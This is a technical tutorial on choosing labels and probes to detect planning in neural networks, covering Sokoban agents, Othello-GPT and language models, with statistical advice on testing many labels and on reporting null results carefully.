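A researcher who doesn't know how a network stores its plans can take candidate labels from the network's design and the rules of its environment before training any probes. Nonlinear probes can then show that a label is close to the right one, and methods that use no labels can find quantities that nobody had thought of. None of these sources guarantees a good label, but together they can narrow the options to a few dozen candidates.

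### Clues from the design and the rules

The output layer is a good starting point for choosing labels because it fixes how the network must represent its current move, but the network may store future moves differently. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela stores future moves on the squares from which its output layer reads the current one, and this worked for destination squares. In the second DRC, the same guess would have suggested the wrong granularity. Taufeeque and colleagues found that this network's output layer reads the next action from four channels, one for each direction, where a channel is one of the 32 numbers that each layer stores for every square. These four channels hold the same information at every square, and editing them changed the agent's next action in 99.7% of cases. A researcher who copied this format would have the probe predict one label for the whole board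 at each future step, but the network stores its later moves square by square.

When a network's activations form a grid of the same shape as the board, a per-location label is the natural choice, and Bush and colleagues used one. This choice assumes that information about a square is stored at the matching position. Taufeeque and colleagues estimate that only 25 of the second DRC's 96 channels line up exactly with the board, and that all but one of the others are off by at most one row and one column. A probe that reads a 3 × 3 patch would therefore cover nearly all the channels.

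The grid also doesn't determine which activations to read. Bush and colleagues probed the cell state of each DRC layer, but the layer also computes a hidden state from the cell state and passes it on. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the second DRC's cell state with its average at the first tick of each step, performance fell by 21%. The same change to the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any level. The two states look similar, so a probe might do equally well on both, but interventions on the hidden state would probably have more effect.

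The rules of the environment show which events a plan has to include. A researcher can write down the rule the network must apply and use its terms in the label. In hindsight, Othello's rule for legal moves suggested the relative frame. The rules help less with choosing the horizon. The agent walks from square to square in both Sokoban and Mini PacMan, but the open-ended label for its arrivals worked only in Sokoban.

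### Running a nonlinear probe first

A nonlinear probe can often predict a label that doesn't match the network's format, as it did with disc colours in Othello-GPT. If a nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the label may be in the wrong frame, or the probe may be computing the answer itself.

The random-network control in *Emergent World Representations* helped rule out the second explanation for Othello-GPT, but it is weaker when testing for plans. A trained Sokoban agent may represent walls, boxes and goal squares clearly. A powerful probe could then solve the puzzle much more easily from the agent's activations than from a random network's, even if the agent had no plan. A better control would use a second trained agent that often takes different routes. In positions where their routes differ, a probe that reads the first agent's plan should predict the first agent's moves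 much better than the second's.

Interventions don't remove the problem if they also rely on a nonlinear map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes tests that use a learned map to match a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm, then check whether changing the activations has the effect the algorithm predicts. With nonlinear maps, scores were nearly perfect throughout the network's training. With linear maps, scores followed the network's performance more closely but were sometimes higher, so the linear maps may also have learned part of the task.

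Restricting the probe helps. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues that the real question is which kinds of nonlinear probe to allow, and that a suitable kind should be stable when the network's coordinates change but its computation doesn't. One candidate is a quadratic probe, which uses both the activations and the products of pairs of them. It remains quadratic under any linear change of coordinates. A quadratic probe can also undo a single multiplication, such as disc ownership times whose turn it is. It needs 528 extra weights per class for the 32 activations at a Sokoban square, which is manageable, but 131,328 for the 512 activations of Othello-GPT.

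A quadratic probe's success would justify looking for a missing factor, though it wouldn't establish that the network has a plan. The researcher could look for the factor by splitting the data, as Nanda did by separating Black's turns from White's.

### Reading plans from single channels

Taufeeque and colleagues found the second DRC's plans without training a new probe. They inspected each of the 96 channels by hand and described what it seemed to mark.

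| Group | Channels | What the activations mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | squares from which a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | squares from which the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action, local | 4 | the next action, at the agent's square |
| Next action, everywhere | 4 | the next action, at every square |
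| Objects | 8 | mainly goal squares, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unexplained | 21 | no clear pattern |

They use the term "path channels" for the 59 channels that mark box movement, agent movement or combined paths. To test whether these channels hold the plan, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute their activations from a single view of the board. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the gap, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

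Because single channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues could trace how the network's weights build it. The relevant weights are in kernels, small grids that determine how the activation at each square depends on the squares around it. Suppose a box on a2 has to go to a goal square on d2, three squares to the right. Some kernels start short segments in the box-right channels at both the box and the goal square. Others extend these segments one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the goal square, until they meet.

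If the route has to turn, other kernels pass the activation to the channel for the new direction. These kernels have smaller weights, so routes tend to go straight until something stops them. Obstacles produce negative activations, which the extension kernels carry back along the segment, erasing it. When a box has two possible routes, the channels for the competing directions suppress each other until one route remains.

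Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by making the kernels that update the hidden state 20% stronger. The network could then solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares. Before the change, it had failed on any larger than 15 × 15, and its activations in large levels had faded as the route grew longer.

Understanding the mechanism can also rule out labels. Discounted visits would probably be a poor label for this network, because they weaken with distance and its activations don't seem to. When Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two routes that each needed two more squares, it chose the route of length 13 over the one of length 7. They conclude that the path channels don't encode length and that the agent usually prefers short routes because they connect sooner.

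This discovery built largely on earlier probing work, which had shown that this type of network stores plans that a linear probe can read. The labels in that work already distinguished boxes from the agent and the four directions from one another. Bush and colleagues had also seen routes growing from both ends. It is hard to tell how much Taufeeque and colleagues would have recognized without that knowledge, but they also found things the earlier labels left out, such as separate channels for moves more than about ten steps away.

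They also reversed the usual direction of probing by predicting each channel's activations from a set of labels. Five labels described the present board, and twelve described future moves. For the box-movement channels, predictions from all the labels had an average correlation of 66% with the actual activations, compared with 21% for predictions from the present-board labels alone. Adding the future labels also raised the correlation for the unexplained channels, from 16% to 40%. Some of these channels probably contain information about the future that doesn't fit any of the descriptions.

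To check four more networks of the same design, Taufeeque and colleagues automated the labelling. They measured how well each channel's activations alone separated squares where a particular move would occur from squares where it wouldn't, and tried different directions, shifts and signs. They found 28 to 36 planning channels in each network. On the original network, the automatic labels for box and agent channels matched the manual ones with an F1 of 73.7%. These results are good evidence that the format is stable across training runs. But the automatic method looks only for moves on a preset list, so it would miss a plan made of anything else.

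### Measuring shared information without a label

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a language model's activations on a prompt have in common with its activations when it later writes each token of the response. This avoids having to name what the model might be planning.

Comparing the raw activations would be impractical because there are too many numbers, so they first compress them. An encoder network converts all the activations on the prompt, except those of the last layer, into one of 256 codes. A decoder tries to reconstruct the activations from the code, and training adjusts both networks to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Another encoder assigns one of 64 codes to the last layer's activations at each later position. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues then count how often each pair of codes occurs together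 and compute the mutual information,

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

This is zero if the codes are independent, and one bit if there are two equally likely codes that always match. Renaming the codes doesn't change it, and it includes relationships that a linear probe would miss. In the Othello example, disc ownership and whose turn it is together share a full bit with disc colour.

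Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued sequences generated by a grammar, and the information shared with the prompt fell quickly with distance, to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens. In the second, the prompt listed the connections of a graph in random order, and the model had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. The shared information stayed high in this task. For paths with two intermediate nodes, the prompt's code shared more information with the node next to the goal than with the node next to the start. They suggest that the model may work backward from the goal.

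The study also tested whether the model represents routes it doesn't take. Each graph had two correct paths and at least one decoy that never reached the goal. For the shorter paths, a model trained on ordinary next-token prediction shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path it didn't write as with a decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was 1.45.

The structure of the prompt may be a simpler explanation for both results. The goal is connected only to the last intermediate node of each correct path, so the prompt lists each of these nodes right beside the number 2. In the shorter task, the start has at least four neighbours, and two of them lead to decoys. A code that recorded only the goal's neighbours would share more information with the last intermediate node than with the first, and more with a correct path than with a decoy. Repeating the analysis on an untrained model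 would show how much of the effect comes from the prompt alone.

Compression also limits what the method can detect. If the model always writes its most probable token, its activations on the prompt determine every later token, so any decline with distance must come from information the code leaves out. The encoder learns to keep whatever helps most with reconstruction, so it may drop a plan that affects only a small part of the activations. In the shorter path task, the encoder reduced about 590,000 numbers to one of 256 codes, or at most 8 bits, and the reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the activations.

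Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested the method on artificial pairs of activations with known mutual information. It ranked the pairs correctly with every number of codes they tried, even when each value corresponded to 16 unrelated token sequences. The activations came from a fixed set of 16,384 examples, so a code could carry the value just by identifying the example. The tests therefore don't show that a code would preserve a plan shared by prompts the encoder has never seen. The researchers compare mutual information values only within a single setting and don't treat them as a direct measure of planning.

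For comparison, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained nonlinear probes on the grammar task, using a larger model. One type predicted the token a fixed distance ahead, and it clearly beat guessing only when predicting the next token. The other predicted the last layer's activations at later positions, and its error was about the same at every distance. Neither result is strong evidence of how far ahead the model plans. Each probe read every layer at every position in the prompt, up to 590,000 numbers, and the researchers partly blame the results on the size of the input and the predicted activations. Fixed-distance labels also suit this grammar poorly because the same phrase can vary in length.

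They also argue that probe scores are misleading in general. If a label is always zero, a probe can predict it perfectly even though the activations contain no information about it. This is a good objection to raw scores, but a baseline that doesn't see the activations would also predict this label perfectly, so the probe would have no advantage over the baseline.

With this method, the experimenter still has to choose which activations to combine, how many codes to use and where in the response to look. For the longer paths, the researchers kept only 4 of the 11 layers and left out the commas. They also counted distance in tokens, which is a fixed horizon. The codes have no stated meaning, so even a strong result wouldn't reveal what the model is planning, though it could suggest a label to try. In the path task, for example, a natural next step would be to train a probe to predict the node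 just before the goal.

### Why no list of labels is complete

Suppose an agent has chosen between two doors. Let $y$ be +1 if it plans to use the left door and −1 if it plans to use the right one. Let $f_1, \dots, f_n$ be other yes/no features of the situation, such as whether the agent is carrying a key, each written as +1 or −1. Assume that the plan and the features are balanced and all independent of one another. For any subset $S$ of the features, we can define another version of the plan variable:

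$$y_S = y \prod_{i \in S} f_i.$$

Anyone who knows the features can convert one version into another, so all of them describe the same choice. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ subsets, including the empty one, and therefore $2^n$ versions. To compare the versions for two different subsets $S$ and $T$, we multiply them. The plan and any features in both subsets appear twice and cancel, because their squares are 1. This leaves

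$$E[y_S\, y_T] = E\Big[\prod_{i \in S \triangle T} f_i\Big] = 0,$$

where $S \triangle T$ contains the features that are in exactly one of the subsets. The versions are therefore uncorrelated.

If the network stores $y_T$ and each of the features separately, none of these correlates with $y_S$, so a linear probe for $y_S$ performs at chance, like the probe for disc colours. Othello is the case with $n = 1$, where the only feature is whose turn it is and the two versions are ownership and colour. With ten features there are 1,024 versions, and a linear probe for one of them can't detect any of the other 1,023.

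Testing all 1,024 might not be enough, because a network could multiply the plan by a more complicated function of the features, such as one that is −1 only when the agent has a key and the nearest door is locked. Any such version must correlate with at least one of the 1,024, because the squares of its correlations with them add up to 1. But if it correlates equally with all of them, each correlation is only 1/32, and a probe for any of them would be right 51.6% of the time. The researcher may also have left a relevant feature off the list.

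### What later layers can use

The strongest reply is that most of these formats are impractical because the network has to use its plan. A later layer first computes weighted sums of activations, so it can respond directly to $y$. If the network stored $y$ multiplied by five features, the later layer would have to multiply by all five again before it could act. Training would need to find both the multiplication and a way to undo it, usually for no benefit.

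If this is right, the network probably stores a version close to what its later layers need. With ten features, only 11 versions differ from a given one by at most one feature (counting the version itself), and 56 differ by at most two. Testing 56 labels is easy when they all come from the same recorded episodes.

A format that later layers can use easily may still be hard for a researcher to probe, although the reply is persuasive about complicated formats. Linear probes failed on Othello-GPT because its format differed from the original label by a single factor. Later layers may also be able to use formats that a linear probe can't read, because attention heads and the gates of a recurrent network can multiply activations as well as add them.

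*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) studied small recurrent networks that learned to read a sequence of tokens and then repeat it, so the networks stored a list of their own future outputs. The researchers first expected each token to have its own linear subspace (a separate set of directions in the activations), and then expected each pair of adjacent tokens to have one. Third, they hypothesized that the network stores each position in the sequence at a different scale.

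For example, suppose the network stores the decimal number 0.101 to mean that the letter A comes first and third in a sequence of three letters. A probe for "A comes third" should output yes for 0.001, 0.011, 0.101 and 0.111, and no for 0.000, 0.010, 0.100 and 0.110. The correct output alternates as the number increases, so a linear probe can't separate the two groups with a single threshold.

This was the only solution the researchers found in networks with 48 or 64 units. Networks with 128 or more units learned to store each position in a separate linear subspace, which suggests that a shortage of space encourages nonlinear formats. Large networks may still run short of space when they have a lot to store. Lee and colleagues also point out that finding one linear feature doesn't justify assuming that another is linear, so a linear map of the board is weak evidence that the plan is linear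 too.

The reply therefore gives researchers a sensible order for testing labels, starting with those closest to what the network needs in order to act. Researchers who follow this order will often find a good label without knowing the network's format in advance. But it gives them no way to know when they have tested enough labels, so the argument from subsets is still a reason not to treat a failed search as complete.

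Nanda's method of splitting the data can replace part of the list. A researcher who suspects $k$ features can divide the data into $2^k$ groups and train one probe on each. All $2^k$ versions made from those features are then equally easy to read. With Bush and colleagues' 106,600 training positions, three features would leave about 13,300 positions per group, but ten would leave about 104.

### Labels that need only one test

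Some labels don't need a probe of their own because they are linear functions of labels that the researcher has already tested. Let $X$ be a table of activations with one row for each position, plus a column of ones for the constant. If $y$ is the list of label values, a linear probe that minimizes squared error predicts

$$\hat{y} = Hy, \quad \text{where } H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top.$$

The matrix $H$ depends only on the activations. For any two labels $y_1$ and $y_2$ and any numbers $a$ and $b$,

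$$H(ay_1 + by_2) = a\hat{y}_1 + b\hat{y}_2.$$

The best prediction of the combined label is the same combination of the separate predictions. This also holds on new data, because the probes' weights combine in the same way. The researcher only has to compute a new score, since the combined label can be easier or harder to predict than its parts.

Training one probe for each number of steps ahead covers every choice of horizon, whether a window or a discount, up to the longest distance tested, because these labels are weighted sums of the single-step labels. For a particular square, let $v_j$ be 1 if the agent will be there in exactly $j$ steps, and 0 otherwise. The number of steps the agent will spend there out of the next 16 is $v_1 + \dots + v_{16}$, and the discounted number of visits is the sum of $\gamma^j v_j$.

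The separate probes may score poorly even when their sum is accurate. If the network represents that the agent will reach c3 but not when, each $v_j$ is hard to predict, but their total may be easy to predict.

The rule is exact for probes that minimize squared error, but only a rough guide for softmax classifiers. It doesn't cover labels that involve a product or a cut-off. For example, whether the agent will visit a square at all isn't a linear function of the number of visits, because two visits count the same as one. The direction of the next arrival also needs its own probe, because it depends on which arrival comes first. The rule can't shorten the list of $2^n$ versions either, because a label can't be a linear function of labels it is uncorrelated with.

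### A procedure for a new gridworld agent

Suppose a new agent has to collect keys, open doors and reach an exit on a 9 × 9 grid. It can turn left, turn right or step forward. The first layers of its network have a 9 × 9 grid of activations, and a later layer has a memory of 256 activations with no grid. A researcher could search for its plans as follows:

1. List the events that determine success, such as picking up a key, opening a door and arriving on a square. Then list the features that could change the frame of a label. In this game, the main ones are the agent's heading and the keys it holds.
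2. Record the agent on levels with several good routes, so that the board alone doesn't determine what it will do. Reserve some levels for a final test. Give the baseline the board, the heading and the keys.
3. Use activation patching, which doesn't require a probe, to find out which activations matter. For the changed board, alter something distant that affects the agent's next action, such as by blocking a corridor. Then patch a single square or layer at a time.
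4. Train linear probes for the next door the agent will open and the compass direction of its next arrival on each square. In the grid layers, read both single squares and 3 × 3 patches. In the memory, train a separate probe for each of the 81 squares, because all 256 activations may contain information about any of them.
5. Split the data by heading, even if a probe has done moderately well. If the weights for "north" when the agent faces north match those for "east" when it faces east, the network probably stores "ahead", and a relative label should work better. Do the same for the keys, and then for pairs of features.
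6. Vary the horizon. Probes for exact distances also provide the results for windows and discounts, while next-event labels need their own probes.
7. If the linear probes still fail, try a quadratic probe and compare its results with those for a second agent that takes different routes. If it succeeds, look for a feature missing from the list.
8. If the quadratic probe fails too, inspect single activations at moments when the agent changes its route, and turn any pattern into a new label.
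9. Stop after a number of labels chosen at the start. Test the best one on the reserved levels and report how many others came before it. Then use its probe's weights to try to send the agent to a different door.

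## What success or failure on a label shows

Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent stores a map of its route that linear probes can read and edit. If they had tested only the numbered list of future actions, they might have reported that the agent doesn't plan. A report of a null result should therefore make only claims that would still be true if a probe for another label succeeded.

### Wording a result

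A careful version of "the network does not plan" names the network, the layer, the position the probe read, the label, the type of probe and the data. For the list experiment, it could be:

In the fully trained Sokoban agent, linear probes on one layer's entire cell state after the third tick predicted the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead, from 1 to 10, only slightly better than linear probes on the board. The probes were trained on 106,600 positions from 3,000 episodes and tested on 25,700 positions from 1,000 episodes with different puzzles.

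This does not rule out a list that is in the hidden state, spans several layers, can be read only by a nonlinear probe, or consists of box pushes instead of the agent's own actions.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a general reason for this caution. If a probe's outputs for two situations differ, the network's activations must differ too, but the activations may still differ when the outputs are the same. A probe that turns 32 numbers into one of five classes gives the same output for many different activations, so its failure can't prove that the activations lack a distinction.

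Researchers can also state how confident they are in a conclusion. In their 2024 study of the second DRC, Taufeeque and colleagues include "lack of explicit search" among their findings but mark it "low confidence". Using probes, they found no sign that the network compares the values of rival plans. The thinking time a level needed also didn't track how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They add that the network may still search, but with a different heuristic.

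*Where's the Plan?* words its positive results carefully. It calls information that a probe can read "planning-compatible", and calls a position a "causally active planning site" only if patching it changes the rhyme. It words its null result on ordinary text more broadly, as evidence that planning-compatible representations are "not a generic property of the residual stream" (the activations that each layer passes to the next). The experiment tested for exact tokens at fixed distances, up to eight places ahead. A model could fail that test and still represent the last word of its sentence or the topic of its next one.

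### Trying many labels

Two frames, three granularities and four horizons already make 24 labels. Suppose the network stores none of them, and each probe has a 5% chance of seeming to beat its baseline by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 0.71.$$

Labels from the same episodes are usually correlated, which tends to lower this figure. But researchers also try several layers and patch sizes. With three layers and two patch sizes, the 24 labels become 144 tests, and the chance would exceed 99.9% if the tests were all independent.

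The remedy is to choose the best label on one set of episodes and test it once on another set, with different puzzles. That single test has a 5% chance of a false success, however many labels the researcher tried on the first set. A researcher who can't record more episodes can instead divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 24 labels, the threshold becomes about 0.2% per test. This keeps the overall chance of a false success at or below 5%, even if the labels are correlated, but makes real plans easier to miss.

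The second set also gives a fairer score. If 24 labels are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 0.02, the highest score will be about 0.04 too high on average.

Choosing the best layer also inflates the result. For each language model, *Where's the Plan?* reports the largest gap across layers between probes at the line break and probes at the next token, with a confidence interval for that layer alone. The test set had 200 couplets, so a difference between two accuracies near 50% has a standard error of up to about 0.05. If there were no real gap, the largest of 62 independent differences would average about 0.12. Neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so the true inflation is smaller and can't explain the gap of 0.38 in Gemma-3-27B. The gap of 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model is less certain, although its interval excludes zero.

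The 5% rate also holds only if the researcher has counted independent examples correctly. Successive positions in a Sokoban episode are very similar, so the researcher should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole episodes. Ma and Rui similarly resample whole pairs of prompts in their patching experiments.

### Comparing scores on different labels

For Box Push Direction, the single-square baseline gets an F1 of 0.96 for NEVER, while the best single-square probe gets at most 0.93 for any direction. The baseline's score is higher because NEVER is so common. A probe's gain therefore needs to be measured separately for each label, against a raw-input baseline for that label.

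One way to express the gain comes from *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geographical knowledge. It defines probe error reduction as

$$\text{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{probe's error}}{\text{control's error}},$$

where the control is a probe trained on shuffled labels. The same formula works with a raw-input baseline in place of the control. For macro F1, we can treat the distance from a perfect score of 1 as the error. The table applies this to the results of Bush and colleagues, using the best layer in each case.

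| Label | Probe reads | Probe | Baseline | Gain | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push Direction | one square | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 91% |
| Box Push Direction | 3 × 3 patch | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 89% |
| Agent Approach Direction | one square | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 81% |
| Agent Approach Direction | 3 × 3 patch | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 81% |

A wider patch cuts the gain by about a third but hardly changes the error reduction, which is higher for the box label with either input. These two labels are unusually easy to compare because they have the same classes, episodes and metric. Error reduction wouldn't make them comparable with the list of future actions, because rescaling can't turn accuracy into macro F1.

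A raw-input baseline doesn't show how much a probe could memorize. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a probe can learn only by memorizing it word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. In ELMo, an early language model, linear probes for the real parts of speech were more accurate at the first layer (97.2%) than at the second (96.6%), but their selectivity was higher at the second layer (31.4 points) than at the first (26.0). The first layer may have scored slightly higher only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

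High selectivity is not enough to show that a network has a plan. A powerful probe that solved the puzzle from the network's representation of the board would do well on the real label and badly on random ones, so it would be highly selective even if the network had no plan. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that high selectivity indicates that the network encodes the property, which is too strong a claim for plans.

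Control labels work best when they test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's place in the chain. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same place in their chains. All 50 main probes beat this control. Their average lead in AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. In Sokoban, a similar control could shuffle labels among positions at the same step of an episode, since the agent has fewer moves left at later steps.

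### Labels that don't require a plan

A label can also be too easy to predict and too coarse to reveal a plan. One example is whether the agent will succeed, predicted at the start of the puzzle. Bush and colleagues' agent solves 97.3% of new puzzles, so a probe that always answers yes would be 97.3% accurate.

Other labels are too near in time to show planning. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained probes to predict the second DRC's next action, which reached F1 scores of 85.0% for left, 91.9% for down and 92.2% for right. The network has to compute its next action in order to move, so these scores would be unsurprising even if it never looked further ahead.

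A linear baseline won't identify every label that can be predicted without planning. Suppose the label is whether the agent will push a box within three steps. An agent next to a box is more likely to do so, but a linear probe can't compute adjacency from the raw board, because that requires multiplying the agent's position by the box's. A probe on a network that represents "next to a box" would beat the baseline even if the network did no planning. A nonlinear baseline trained on the raw board would be a fairer comparison.

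An even better test uses the same board with two different futures. Bush and colleagues' corridor puzzles allow this, because the agent's first push normally blocks the corridor but often clears the way if the researchers first make the agent stand still for a few steps. Longer corridors require more waiting. With the shorter corridors, the agent needed one step or less to solve at least half the levels, but with corridors of length 14 it needed three steps.

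The board doesn't change while the agent waits, so any baseline given only the board must predict the same first push with and without the delay. A researcher could probe the first step of a run without the delay and the last waiting step of a run with the delay. If the probe predicted the blocking push in the first case and the clearing push in the second, the board alone couldn't explain its success. The comparison has to use the last waiting step because the activations at the first step are identical in both runs.

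### Why the best-predicted label may not be the one the network uses

A network might store its route in a noisy form that later layers use, and also keep a cleaner copy that they don't use. A probe would score higher on the cleaner copy. In most of the language models that Ma and Rui tested, the rhyme was readable at the line break but the model didn't use it. In the second DRC, the next box was easier to predict than the agent's directions but less useful for steering.

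Interventions can reveal such differences, but their results depend on the strength of the edit. To raise a probe's logit $p \cdot h$ to a chosen strength $\alpha$, Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest change that will do it:

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)\,\frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}.$$

If the edit strength $\alpha$ is too low, the edit has little effect, and if it is too high, the agent may act randomly. The best strength was 10 for agent directions and 40 for the next box, so using one strength for every label could have made some labels look less important than they are. The paper also suggests that some edits may fail because they change only one square and leave contradictory information on the others. A report of a failed intervention should therefore be worded as carefully as a report of a failed probe, and should state the strength used and the squares edited.

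A successful intervention needs a control, because any large disturbance might change behaviour. Ma and Rui replaced the activations for a rhyme word with zeros, or with activations from a sentence about the weather, and the models almost never switched to the new rhyme. When they patched in activations for the new rhyme word instead, the models switched up to 90% of the time in Qwen3-32B and 96% in Gemma-3-27B. They also point out that information might affect the output only when a researcher inserts it. Removing the information from a normal run and checking whether the behaviour disappears would help test this.

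Evidence from training is weaker. Over the first 50 million steps, Bush and colleagues found a strong correlation between their probes' scores and the number of extra levels the agent solved when given time to think. We would expect this if the agent used the map, but many other abilities probably improved over the same period.

### Auditing a null result

Suppose researchers study an agent that delivers parcels on a 10 × 10 grid. It can turn left, turn right or step forward. The third layer of its network has 64 activations for each square. The researchers train a linear probe to read the whole layer and predict which compass direction the agent will face eight steps later. They train it on 20,000 positions from 500 episodes and test it on 4,000 positions from another 100. The probe is 31% accurate, compared with 30% for a linear baseline given the board and the agent's current heading.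 The researchers conclude that "the network does not plan".

After a null result, the first check is whether the experiment could have detected a plan. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotional responses to audio, describes a null result from an experiment whose positive controls had all passed. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual.

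If the 4,000 test positions were independent, the margin of error on the probe's accuracy would be about 1.4 percentage points. If the positions within each episode were so alike that each episode counted as a single position, it would be about 9 points. The true margin is probably between these, so the test could have missed a small advantage. The amount of training data is a bigger concern, because the probe reads 6,400 activations and has only about three training positions per activation. The researchers should check whether its accuracy is still rising as they add training data.

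Delays are a less convincing excuse. Suppose the agent stores an accurate list of compass directions, but other traffic holds it up on 5% of steps. It would complete eight steps without a delay 66% of the time. If the label still matched the list in 30% of the other cases, a probe that read the list perfectly would be about 76% accurate. With enough training data, a score of 31% would therefore rule out a list that is accurate, linearly readable and stored in this layer as compass directions. It would not rule out these alternatives:

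| What the report tested | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| compass directions | directions relative to the agent's heading |
| one label for the whole board | a map with a direction on each square |
| exactly eight steps ahead | the next visit to a square, or a shorter plan |
| layer 3 | other layers |
| a linear probe | products of activations |

The report could instead conclude: "In this agent, a linear probe on all of layer 3 predicted the compass direction the agent would face exactly eight steps later with 31% accuracy, compared with 30% for a linear probe given the board and current heading. We trained the probe on 20,000 positions from 500 episodes and tested it on 4,000 positions from 100 others. We did not test relative directions, maps of the route, other layers or nonlinear formats."

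The most informative label to try next is the compass direction in which the agent will next arrive on each square. This label changes both the granularity and the horizon, so a success wouldn't show which of the two caused the original failure. But it has the best evidence from other networks that store a grid, and it solves the data problem because a single-square probe gets 100 examples from every position, or 2 million in total.

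The second label is the direction the agent will face in eight steps relative to its current heading. Only the coordinate frame changes, so the researchers can keep the same probe, layer and episodes. If the network stores its heading and its future turns separately, a linear probe could fail on the compass label and succeed on this one. The researchers have to retrain the baseline for the new label, because "ahead" is easy to guess if the agent often goes straight.

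| Next arrival on each square | Relative direction in eight steps | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fails | the network stores a map of its route |
| fails | succeeds | the network stores future directions relative to its heading |
| succeeds | succeeds | it may store both, so interventions should compare their effects |
| fails | fails | three labels have failed at layer 3, and other layers and formats are still open |

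If the network stored neither label, two independent tests at the 5% level would have a 9.75% chance of producing at least one false success. The researchers should therefore confirm any success on new episodes before trying to use it to steer the agent.
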